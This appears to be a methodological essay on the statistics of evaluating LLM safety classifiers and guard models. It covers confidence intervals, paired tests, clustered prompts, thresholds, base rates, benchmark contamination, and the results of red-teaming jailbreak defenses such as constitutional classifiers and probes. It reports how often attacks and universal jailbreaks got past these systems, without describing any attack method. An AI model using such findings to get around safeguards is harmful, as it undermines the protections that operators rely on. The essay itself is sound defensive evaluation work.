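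Switching off a component in a trained classifier avoids the random difference between two training runs, because both versions have the same weights. The measured effect may still be specific to those weights. In LLaDA-Guard, the full scoring method beat the direct one on all five test sets, by an average of 4.06 points, but only retraining the model with other seeds would show how much that average gain varies.

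## How much results depend on the size of the test set

Training a classifier many times doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing it on a limited number of prompts. Another sample of prompts would give a somewhat different score, and a gain of a point or two in an ablation table may reflect changed results on only a handful of prompts.

### The error of a single score

If a classifier gets a share p of n independent test items right, the standard error of p is

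√(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 90% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.3 points, so its 95% interval extends about 2.6 points each way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The sample size for recall includes only the harmful items, and the sample size for the false positive rate (FPR) includes only the harmless ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so the confidence interval describes the likely score on that population. Test sets for safety classifiers are rarely random samples of real traffic, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the interval shows.

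The formula works poorly on small test sets and for scores close to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the intervals do worse near 100%. A classifier with a true recall of 99% has a 37% chance of catching all 100 harmful prompts in a test (0.99¹⁰⁰). The formula then gives 100% ± 0, which excludes the true recall. Across all possible outcomes, the interval would contain the true recall only about 63% of the time.

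For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

LR-Guard caught 191 of the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest. The simple formula puts its recall between 92.6% and 98.4%, and the Wilson interval runs from 91.7% to 97.6%.

### Two classifiers tested on the same items

Suppose that developers test a classifier with and without a component on the same 500 prompts (an invented example):

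| | Right without the component | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the component | 438 | 16 |
| Wrong with it | 8 | 38 |

The accuracy is 90.8% with the component and 89.2% without it. The 476 prompts that both versions get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to this difference. It depends only on b = 16, the prompts that only the full version gets right, and c = 8, the prompts that only the reduced version gets right:

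- Difference: (b − c)/n = 8/500 = 1.6 points
- Standard error: √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(24 − 64/500)/500 = 0.98 points
- 95% interval: 1.6 ± 1.9, or −0.3 to 3.5 points

McNemar's test uses the same two counts, b and c. If the component made no difference, each of the 24 prompts would be equally likely to favor either version. The exact test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8, in either direction, as about 0.15. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models using a quicker approximation that checks (b − c)²/(b + c) against a chi-squared distribution. The approximation gives p = 0.10 in the example, but the exact test is safer with so few prompts.

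Ignoring the pairing and combining the two separate standard errors gives √(1.29² + 1.39²) = 1.90 points, about twice the correct figure, and an interval from −2.1 to 5.3. The standard error roughly doubles here because the two versions share 38 failures. If they shared no failures, with b and c unchanged, their accuracies would be 98.4% and 96.8%, and both methods would give almost the same standard error.

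Many papers report only the two accuracies, but the same pair of accuracies can come with strong evidence of a difference or almost none. In the example, 90.8% and 89.2% would also result from b = 8 and c = 0, where the exact p is 0.008, or from b = 54 and c = 46, where it is 0.48. Developers can resolve this by publishing b and c, or the verdict on every item. Miller recommends that papers report the paired difference, its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores.

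### Recovering counts from percentages

A percentage multiplied by the size of the test set gives the number of items it represents. In Na's benchmark table, GuardReasoner-1B has an F1 score of 99.0 on SimpleSafetyTests and GuardReasoner-3B has 100.0. This set has 100 prompts, all harmful, so false positives are impossible and F1 depends only on recall. A classifier that flagged every input would therefore score 100. One that catches 98 prompts has an F1 of 2 × 98/(2 × 98 + 2), or 99.0%, so the two models differ by two prompts.

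When a paper doesn't give the size of a test set, you can often work it out from the steps between the percentages. In the cyber-misuse results of Kramár and colleagues, the false-positive rates on harmless multi-turn conversations include 1.64%, 3.28%, 4.92% and 6.56%, all multiples of 1/61. The selected probe's rate of 11.48% is 7/61 and the AlphaEvolve probe's 6.56% is 4/61, so the gap of almost five points is three conversations. Even if the selected probe also raised all four of the AlphaEvolve probe's false alarms, giving b = 3 and c = 0, the exact p would be 0.25. A lead of k items can't have a two-sided p below 2¹⁻ᵏ, so a lead of fewer than six items never reaches the usual 0.05 level.

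The test set sizes implied by miss rates may not match the stated sizes. The paper's appendix lists 320 multi-turn test items without dividing them into harmful and harmless. The miss rates on multi-turn attacks are multiples of 1/259, which is consistent with a split of 259 harmful and 61 harmless items. But the appendix lists 918 short attacks and 1,718 long ones, while nearly all the miss rates for these are multiples of 1/431 and 1/231, respectively. The test sets used for short and long attacks seem to be much smaller than the listed ones, perhaps because the researchers removed items that overlapped with the training data.

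The attention probe trained on long inputs is an exception. Its miss rate on long attacks, 1.34%, matches 23/1,718 but no multiple of 1/231. The researchers may have tested it on a different set of attacks from the other probes, which would make the comparison less reliable. The evidence for this is weak, since about one in six two-decimal percentages would match some fraction of 1,718 by chance.

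### Intervals for F1 and weighted scores

F1 is not an average over items, so the formulas for proportions don't apply to it. Researchers can use the bootstrap instead, this time resampling test items rather than seeds. Each item keeps its label and both classifiers' predictions, which preserves the pairing. Researchers compute the difference in F1 on each of 10,000 resamples, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those differences are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

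For an average over several test sets, such as Na's headline F1, researchers should resample within each set and recalculate the whole average each time. For a single model, LR-Guard's counts on XSTest give an F1 of 95.3. By calculation from those counts, resampling would give a standard error of about 1.1 points and an interval of roughly 93 to 97.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that bootstrap intervals for accuracy were also too narrow on small test sets. They suggest Bayesian methods for such sets, partly because these extend easily to F1.

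A weighted average of error rates does have a simple formula, which Kramár and colleagues used for the error bars on their Gemini classifiers. If test group g has weight w, error rate p and n items, its contribution to the variance of the overall error is

(w / sum of all weights)² × p(1 − p)/n.

The standard error for Gemini 2.5 Flash is about 0.2 percentage points, using the recovered counts and counting each group once. The 812 long harmless prompts account for about a third of the variance because they are few and have a weight of 50. The 33,132 short harmless prompts have the same weight but account for less than 1%. Adding long prompts would make the result noticeably more precise, but adding short ones would not.

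The error bars for Gemini cover only the sampling of test items, while those for the probes cover only the choice of seed. The overlap between two bars therefore doesn't show how likely it is that one classifier is really better.

### Many prompts from one request

All these calculations assume that each test item is independent of the others. Kramár and colleagues made 17,108 jailbreak prompts by applying a list of known tricks to their short attack requests. If there were 431 requests, as the percentages suggest, each produced about 40 prompts. A classifier that recognizes the topic of a request will probably catch many of its variants, and one that doesn't may miss most of them.

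Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.74% of these prompts. The standard error is 0.2 points if all 17,108 results are independent, but 1.4 points if every variant of a request gets the same verdict. Between these extremes, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 8.8 and the standard error roughly triples. The prompts also share tricks, so estimating how the classifier will handle new tricks requires a test with many different ones, and adding more requests won't help much.

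Miller measured the effect on three general benchmarks, using Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | How the questions are related | Standard error, ignoring clusters | Standard error, allowing for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Several questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

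DROP has 9,622 questions, but its result is only about as precise as one from 1,030 independent questions (9,622 divided by the square of 1.34/0.44, allowing for rounding). RACE-H also groups its questions by passage but loses little precision, so researchers have to measure how much precision grouping loses on each test set.

To allow for clusters when comparing two classifiers, researchers can score each item +1 if only the first classifier is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. They subtract the average score from each item's score, total the results within each cluster, and sum the squares of those totals. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of items n, is the standard error. Suppose the 500 prompts in the earlier example were four variants each of 125 requests, and all four variants of a request always gave the same result. The 16 wins would then come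 from four requests and the 8 losses from two, and the standard error would be 1.95 points instead of 0.98.

They could also bootstrap whole requests instead of single prompts or, as Krishnamachari recommends, reduce each independent unit to one number before calculating anything. Neither method makes up for having very few requests. Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals that allow for clusters were too narrow on small tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a newer paper on planning evaluations, also addresses the need to count independent sources as well as items.

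### Testing many components at once

If none of ten components has an effect and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one test gives p < 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for ten is 0.005. If two classifiers differ on 24 prompts, a split of 18 to 6 is significant for a single planned comparison, but ten comparisons require a split of at least 20 to 4.

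Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A team with one main question can also name the comparison that answers it before running the tests and treat the others as exploratory.

Young's ten guard models form 45 pairs, so the corrected significance threshold is 0.05/45, or 0.0011. Young reports that the top model, Qwen3Guard-8B, was significantly better than each of the others, with p below 0.001. It classified 85.3% of 1,445 prompts correctly, against 82.8% for second-place WildGuard-7B, a difference of about 36 prompts. For that difference to give p below 0.001, there could be at most about 120 prompts that only one of the two models got right. WildGuard would then have to share at least about 80% of Qwen3Guard's errors (calculated from the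 reported accuracies). That is possible, but Young doesn't report how many prompts each model alone got right. The sources listed for the test set also add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total.

The same study includes an ablation of seven prompt templates on five of the models. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 62.4% with a template written for ShieldGemma and 60.2% with its own, a difference of about 32 prompts. Suppose the two templates led to different verdicts on 200 prompts. A single test would then give p = 0.02, but the ShieldGemma template was the best of six alternatives, and a Bonferroni correction would raise p to 0.14. Young concludes that a model's own template isn't always the best one. The LlamaGuard result may support this, but we can't tell without knowing how many prompts actually got different verdicts, and in which direction.

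Correcting for multiple comparisons only works if readers know how many comparisons the developers made. If a paper tests twenty components but reports only the three that helped, it will seem to need a correction for three comparisons instead of twenty.

### How large a test needs to be

Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a gain of δ. For two classifiers that always give the same verdict on the same item, it reduces to

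n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²,

where d is the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 0.05 level. Arithmetic gives these approximate sizes:

| Real gain | d = 2% | d = 5% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6,270 | 15,690 | 31,390 |
| 1 point | 1,560 | 3,920 | 7,840 |
| 2 points | 380 | 970 | 1,950 |
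| 3 points | Impossible | 430 | 860 |

These are counts of harmful items if the gain is in recall, and of harmless items if the gain is a drop in the FPR. Developers can estimate d by running both versions on a small pilot set. Miller's example assumes less agreement between the models and needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points. He suggests new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, but the table shows that this is too few to detect gains of a point or less unless the two classifiers almost always agree.

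The invented test with 500 prompts had d = 4.8%. If the real gain were 1.6 points, a test would need about 1,460 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 prompts, the chance is about 37%. At that size, a measured gain would have to be at least about 1.9 points to be significant, so every significant gain would overstate the real one.

Running a model several times on each item makes its score more precise when its answers vary. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the score's variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The benefit is probably smaller for guard models, because their verdicts are fairly stable. In Na's test, regenerating the reasoning changed only about 5% of majority verdicts. Miller advises against reducing this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting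 that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because this changes the behavior that researchers want to measure.

### Rare errors

A classifier that makes no errors on a test can still have a substantial error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on p at about 3/n. The ordinary attention probe tested by Kramár and colleagues flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts. With 95% confidence, its true false positive rate on such prompts is below 3/812, or 0.37%. At that upper limit, it would flag 3,700 of every million such prompts. Another probe missed none of the 231 long attacks, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.3% at the same confidence level.

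With 5 false positives in 5,000 harmless inputs, the measured FPR is 0.1%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, so its upper end is about seven times its lower end. The Wilson interval is only slightly narrower, from 0.04% to 0.23%. A threshold that developers set to flag 0.1% of such a sample is just as uncertain, because it depends on the scores of only a few inputs.

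The precision of a rare error rate depends mainly on the number of errors observed, k, because the standard error is about 1/√k of the rate. To estimate a false positive rate near 0.1% to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, researchers need about 96 false positives, and therefore about 96,000 harmless inputs.

Rare errors are just as hard to compare. Suppose one classifier makes 5 false positives on the 5,000 inputs and another makes 10. Even if all 5 were among the 10, the exact p would be 0.06, and with no overlap it would be 0.30. A test with 5,000 inputs can't reliably detect a doubling of an FPR this low.

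### Wrong labels in the test set

If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, independently of the classifiers' outputs, the measured difference in accuracy between two classifiers is on average the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5% wrong labels, a 2-point gain is measured as 1.8 points on average, and a perfect classifier scores 95%. The average effect is small, but a few wrong labels can change the result of a particular test.

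When two classifiers disagree on an item, one of them matches the label. Correcting a wrong label on such an item therefore moves it from b to c or from c to b, which changes the difference between b and c by two. In the earlier example, where b = 16 and c = 8, correcting two labels could change the split to 18 and 6, with an exact p of 0.02, or to 14 and 10, with a p of 0.54. Wrong labels may also be more common among these 24 prompts than in the rest of the set, because classifiers tend to disagree on borderline cases.

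To correct the difference in accuracy, the developers only need to recheck the labels of the 24 prompts on which the verdicts differ, because prompts with identical verdicts never affect that difference. The people who recheck them shouldn't know which classifier gave which verdict. For recall, the FPR and F1, the labels of the other prompts matter too, because they determine how many prompts count as harmful.

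Consistent labeling errors distort results more than random ones, because a component can gain points by reproducing them. Suppose 4% of the test labels are wrong in a consistent way, and a new component leads the classifier to reproduce half of those errors. The classifier's measured accuracy rises by 2 points while its true accuracy falls by 2. A larger test set with the same labeling errors would only make this false gain look more certain.

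Agreement between annotators doesn't rule out such errors. For the 145 new prompts that Young wrote, the annotators' agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since 135 of the prompts were supposed to be refused, this works out to about two disagreements. Yet one of Young's examples of a new attack is the question "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Someone defending a company might well ask this, and a guard model that allows it may be right. Young found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of sampling error on the smaller, new set is about 8 points, too small to explain this drop, but debatable labels could account for part of it.

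## Rescoring at other thresholds and on other data

Even with a large, correctly labeled test set, a component's measured gain depends on where the developers set the threshold, how they combine different errors into one score, and which inputs they test. Changing any of these can shrink the gain or turn it into a loss, even though the classifiers stay the same.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

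Ablation tables for guard models often report F1 at a default threshold such as 0.5, on test sets where a large share of the prompts is harmful. In use, harmful inputs may be far rarer. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is harmful (the base rate) and a classifier has a recall of 90%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are harmful and it catches 90 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the FPR:

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
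|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A component that lowers the FPR can therefore matter a great deal in use and hardly change a benchmark score. Take the classifier with an FPR of 0.1% and two possible additions. One raises recall from 90% to 95%, and the other cuts the FPR to 0.05%:

| | F1 if half the inputs are harmful | F1 if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
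|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.7 | 15.1 |
| With higher recall | 97.4 | 15.9 |
| With lower FPR | 94.7 | 26.1 |

By F1, the first addition is better on the benchmark, but the second is better in traffic. Neither score is enough to decide which one to build. Per million inputs, the first catches five more attacks and the second avoids 500 false alarms, and catching five requests for help with a weapon may matter more than avoiding 500 mistaken refusals.

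Threshold-free scores avoid the arbitrary 0.5 threshold, but they include thresholds that nobody would use. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the FPR from 0 to 100%, so a classifier's recall at FPRs below 1% can change its AUC by at most 0.01. The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to the highest-scoring inputs, but it depends on the base rate. For a classifier that scores inputs at random, this area is about 0.5 on a balanced test and about 0.0001 in the traffic above.

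Recall at a threshold that flags, say, 1% of harmless inputs is closer to what an operator needs, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. Even 1% is high when attacks are rare, as the first table shows.

### Reasoning at a low false-positive rate

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini and colleagues ran the same models with and without written reasoning and compared them at several FPRs. To get a score after reasoning, they let the model finish, added the opening of the answer field, and compared the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. The table gives averages over nine safety test sets for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general language model that they prompted to classify without fine-tuning it:

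| Score | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Recall at 15% FPR | 78.1% | 78.1% |

Reasoning raises accuracy by 1.3 points, barely changes AUC, and lowers recall at 1% FPR by 12 points. Answering directly gave 2 to 18 points higher recall at 1% FPR in all five general language models that the researchers tested on safety without fine-tuning.

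The loss was larger still for the Llama model they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 3.6 points but cut its recall at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%. The mismatch between training and testing described earlier puts the direct version at a disadvantage, so it can't easily explain that version's higher recall.

Chegini and colleagues blame overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. For one harmless prompt, the estimated probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on, and the average over all false alarms rose similarly. Some of this rise was unavoidable, because the researchers averaged over harmless inputs that the model ended up flagging, and those had to finish with high scores.

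A rough calculation supports the explanation. At the default threshold, the fine-tuned model with reasoning flagged 76.9% of harmful examples and 15.3% of harmless ones. Lowering the FPR to 1% removes about 14 of every 15 false alarms. If the scores contained no information about which flags were correct, the same proportion of correct flags would be lost, and recall would be about 5% (76.9/15.3). Actual recall was 13.8%, which is closer to 5% than to the 40.0% without reasoning.

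Whether reasoning helps or hurts can also depend on how researchers obtain the score. For QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, recall at 1% FPR was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without when the score came from word probabilities. When the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, recall was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so many inputs tie. If 5% of harmless inputs share the top score, no threshold can flag just 1% of them, and recall at 1% FPR is zero. This happened on several test sets.

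Na found a similar gap between LeanGuard, the small encoder that outputs only verdicts, and GuardReasoner-1B, a reasoning guard model. LeanGuard's F1 was less than a point higher, but its recall at 1% FPR was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for GuardReasoner-1B. Na took the reasoning model's score from the probability of the word for a harmful verdict. Na points out that stretching or compressing these scores wouldn't change the result, because recall at a fixed FPR depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. But extracting the scores differently can change the ranking, as it did for QwQ-32B. Na lists the choice of extraction method as a limitation and claims only that LeanGuard keeps substantially more recall.

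This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models have different architectures. Na trained two versions of Llama, one with reasoning and one without, and comparing those would be a better test. But the paper gives only their F1 scores, which are nearly equal, and the two versions could still differ greatly at a low FPR.

### A new threshold for every version

Suppose a component adds 0.1 to the score of every input, harmful or harmless. It is useless, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the developers remove it and keep the threshold at 0.5, harmful inputs that used to score between 0.5 and 0.6 are no longer flagged. Recall might fall from 90% to 80%, and the component would appear to contribute 10 points in the ablation table. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would make the classifier flag the same inputs as before.

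Developers can avoid this by choosing a rule in advance, such as an FPR of 1%, and using it to set each version's threshold. They should set the thresholds on data separate from the test set. With 300 harmless test examples, an FPR of 1% allows three false alarms, so the lowest possible threshold is the fourth-highest harmless score. That threshold would flag an average of about 1.3% (4/301) of new harmless inputs of the same kind. Chegini and colleagues appear to have set their thresholds on the test sets. They did so for both versions, so this is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points.

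The separate data also has to resemble the inputs the classifier will receive. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold of every cyber-misuse probe on short inputs. One probe, which uses the highest score of any token, flagged 1.9% of short harmless coding prompts but 44% of long ones. It missed none of the long attacks, but that is weak evidence of accuracy when it flags so many harmless prompts.

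### A weight chosen on the test set

Thresholds are not the only settings that developers can fit to test data. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues combined the raw scores of two classifiers as

αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

and chose the α that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. They set the thresholds on other data, a collection of ordinary conversations.

Because α was chosen on the test set, the combination could not do worse there than the better of its two classifiers, since α = 1 gives the first classifier alone and α = 0 gives the second. Only the size of the improvement is therefore evidence that combining helps. Combining the probe with a small external classifier improved robustness substantially, while combining two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. α was tuned for both pairs, so tuning probably doesn't explain the difference.

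Cunningham and colleagues also report that equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and the small classifier. This is a reasonable defense, though it relies on the same test data. Someone who had seen no results would probably have chosen α = 0.5, so tuning contributed little to its performance. Fitting one number to about 7,000 exchanges also leaves limited room for overfitting. It would be cleaner to choose α using attacks from half of the people who tried to break the system and test it on attacks from the other half. The researchers had already made this kind of split to keep the classifiers' training data out of the test.

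Chegini and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging the scores with and without reasoning, weighted equally. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the average had an accuracy of 82.2%, higher than either version alone. Its recall at 1% FPR was 33.0%, about 3 points below the version without reasoning. Averaging also requires the full reasoning for every input.

### Short inputs and long ones

A change in the data can alter a component's value even more than a change in the threshold. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on short requests and on near-million-token inputs, which they made by placing a request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories. The table compares the plain attention probe with the selected rolling-window probe:

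| | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 9.98% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.88% | 3.03% |
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.23% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 10.07% | 6.71% |

The percentages correspond to 43 misses for the attention probe and 37 for the rolling-window probe among 431 short attacks, and to 203 and 7 among 231 long ones. The window catches six more short attacks, but with more than twice as many false alarms on ordinary traffic. Applying the researchers' weights (50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions) to the short rows alone gives an error of 1.5% for the attention probe and 1.6% for the rolling-window probe. A team that tested only short inputs would conclude that the window doesn't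 help, and might remove it.

The attention probe also did slightly better than a rolling-window version (median AUC 0.983 versus 0.979) on the ordinary classification tasks mentioned earlier, whose test data resembled the training data. Kramár and colleagues accept that the plain attention probe may be the best choice when inputs in use don't differ much from the training data.

Length is a problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as well as for probes. It missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. The long attacks in the test were all requests surrounded by code, so the test doesn't show whether the window also helps when an attacker spreads a request over many pages. That kind of attack could be harder for a probe that reads 10 tokens at a time.

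### How the weights change the ranking

The attention probe's overall error was only 3.53%, although it missed nearly nine out of ten long attacks. The overall errors in the paper can be reproduced by averaging the error rates within each kind of data and then weighting the three averages. For the attention probe, this gives

(50 × 0.15 + 5 × 35.9 + 2 × 6.7) / 57 ≈ 3.5%.

Each of the five attack sets gets 1/57 of the total weight, so missing every long attack would add only 1.75 percentage points to a probe's overall error.

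Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and the classifiers rank differently under that weight than under a weight of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash has no threshold to adjust, so it made the same errors under both weights, but it ranked first of 16 classifiers with a weight of 5 and eighth of 15 with a weight of 1. The plain attention probe rose from ninth to third under the weight of 1, although with its new settings it missed 92% of long attacks.

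These results also show why a change of metric calls for new thresholds. Applying the new weights to the old verdicts gives an error of about 1.1% for the attention probe and 1.6% for the rolling-window probe. After the researchers adjusted both probes to the new weights, the rolling-window probe had the lower error, at 0.88% against 0.94%. They seem to have chosen new seeds as well as new thresholds, because the attention probe missed fewer jailbreaks than before but more of every other kind of attack.

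The researchers raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the probes were missing too many. The reason is sensible, but they made the change after seeing results. Readers can judge the weights by working out how many false alarms count as much as one missed attack. If 1 input in 10,000 were an attack, that number would be about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic with weights of 50 and 5, and about 200 with weights of 50 and 1. An operator who thinks a missed attack is much worse than that should recalculate the ranking from the separate error rates.

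### Public benchmarks and new prompts

A component can also look better than it is if it helps mainly with prompts that resemble the benchmark. Young's November 2025 test of ten guard models suggests how large this problem might be. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, many of them presenting harmful requests as academic research or ordinary business. All ten models did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the 57-point drop mentioned earlier, from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

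The two sets differ in their share of harmful prompts as well as in novelty. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard model that never flagged anything would therefore score 38.5% on the public prompts and 6.9% on the new ones, a drop of almost 32 points due entirely to the larger share of harmful prompts.

For Qwen3Guard, this difference explains only a small part of the drop. The model made 117 errors on the public prompts, so even if every error was a missed attack, it caught at least 85% of the 800 harmful prompts. It classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%. Its recall therefore fell by at least 49 percentage points.

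Young suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training. This is plausible, since 500 of the harmful ones are jailbreaks people shared in 2022 and 2023. But the new prompts may also be harder, and some of their labels are debatable. If accuracy also fell on another set of new prompts, written in the same styles as the public ones, familiarity with the benchmark would be the more likely cause.

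Young also argues that the ability to generalize should be the main metric for guard models, ahead of overall accuracy. But a model can have a small drop in accuracy and still be a poor classifier. Flagging prompts by tossing a coin would give about 50% accuracy on both sets, with no drop, and would beat Qwen3Guard on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest drop, was also one of two models that sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict. Recall and the FPR on each set would be more informative than the drop in accuracy.

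Young compared finished models, so the study can't show which of their components fit the benchmarks too closely. An ablation could easily make such a component look useful. Suppose developers add a training set that happens to contain many of the public jailbreaks, and recall on the 800 harmful public prompts rises by 10 points. That is 80 more prompts caught, too many to explain by sampling error. Retraining with other seeds would give much the same gain, and testing on more prompts from the same collections would confirm it. But if the added data taught the classifier only to recognize those jailbreaks, the gain on new attacks would be close to zero. The developers would find this out only by repeating the ablation on prompts written after they had collected the training data.

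## Red-teaming and production traffic

New prompts show how a classifier handles attacks it hasn't seen before, but those prompts don't change in response to the classifier. Real attackers notice which requests fail and change them. Developers therefore pay testers to try to break the system, which is called red-teaming, to see how well it resists such attackers. They also run it on live traffic to measure how often it interferes with ordinary users' requests.

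### Attackers who adapt

Ablation on a fixed test set can understate or overstate a component's value because attackers adapt. Suppose only component C catches a certain kind of attack, which makes up 1% of the attacks in the test set. Removing C lowers recall on that set by one point, but attackers who discover the gap could all use it, and recall could then fall towards zero. Conversely, a component that catches 30% of recorded attacks may add little if attackers can easily switch to a kind it doesn't recognize.

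The two kinds of test gave very different results for the first version of Anthropic's system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for prompts and one for responses, using examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On a fixed set of synthetic attacks, the classifiers cut attack success from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of transforming the prompts produced answers to all ten target questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the system also resisted universal jailbreaks (single strategies that work on most questions in a domain).

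For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by the new technique. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

In two months of paid red-teaming, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. But that prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist attack.

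Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts while adding the defenses one at a time. Attack success was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The researchers think the 16% figure is so low because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The prompts were written to attack the complete system. People attacking a system with only the prompt classifier would have written different ones, and more than 2% might have succeeded, so the response classifier may reduce attack success by more than the 1.5 points measured here.

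Red-teaming can also expose faults outside the classifier. In the prototype test, a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak.

### Four systems under attack

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

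- **Last generation:** a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, with one classifier for prompts and a smaller one that sees only the response.
- **Exchange classifier:** a single classifier that reads the response together with the prompt, so it can recognize a harmful answer that looks harmless on its own.
- **Two-stage cascade:** a small exchange classifier that screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
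- **Production grade:** a probe that screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For those cases, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Paid red-teamers received eight questions and tried to find one attack that would work on all of them. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

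| System | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per million queries | Relative cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

### What 15 vulnerabilities can show

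Cunningham and colleagues write that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the last generation. The figures in the table give a ratio of 2.1. Both ratios are based on only 13 vulnerabilities in one system and 2 in the other.

If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 226/921 chance, or 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange system. About 3.7 would be expected there. The probability of finding two or fewer is

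0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25.

Even if the new design made no difference, a gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favor would occur about one time in four. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the exchange classifier's rate to the old classifier's rate is very wide, from 1/19 to 2.

The other comparisons are no firmer:

- The production system's single vulnerability has a one-sided probability of about 0.15 when compared with the last generation and 0.51 when compared with the two-stage cascade. There is almost no evidence that it is more robust than the cascade.
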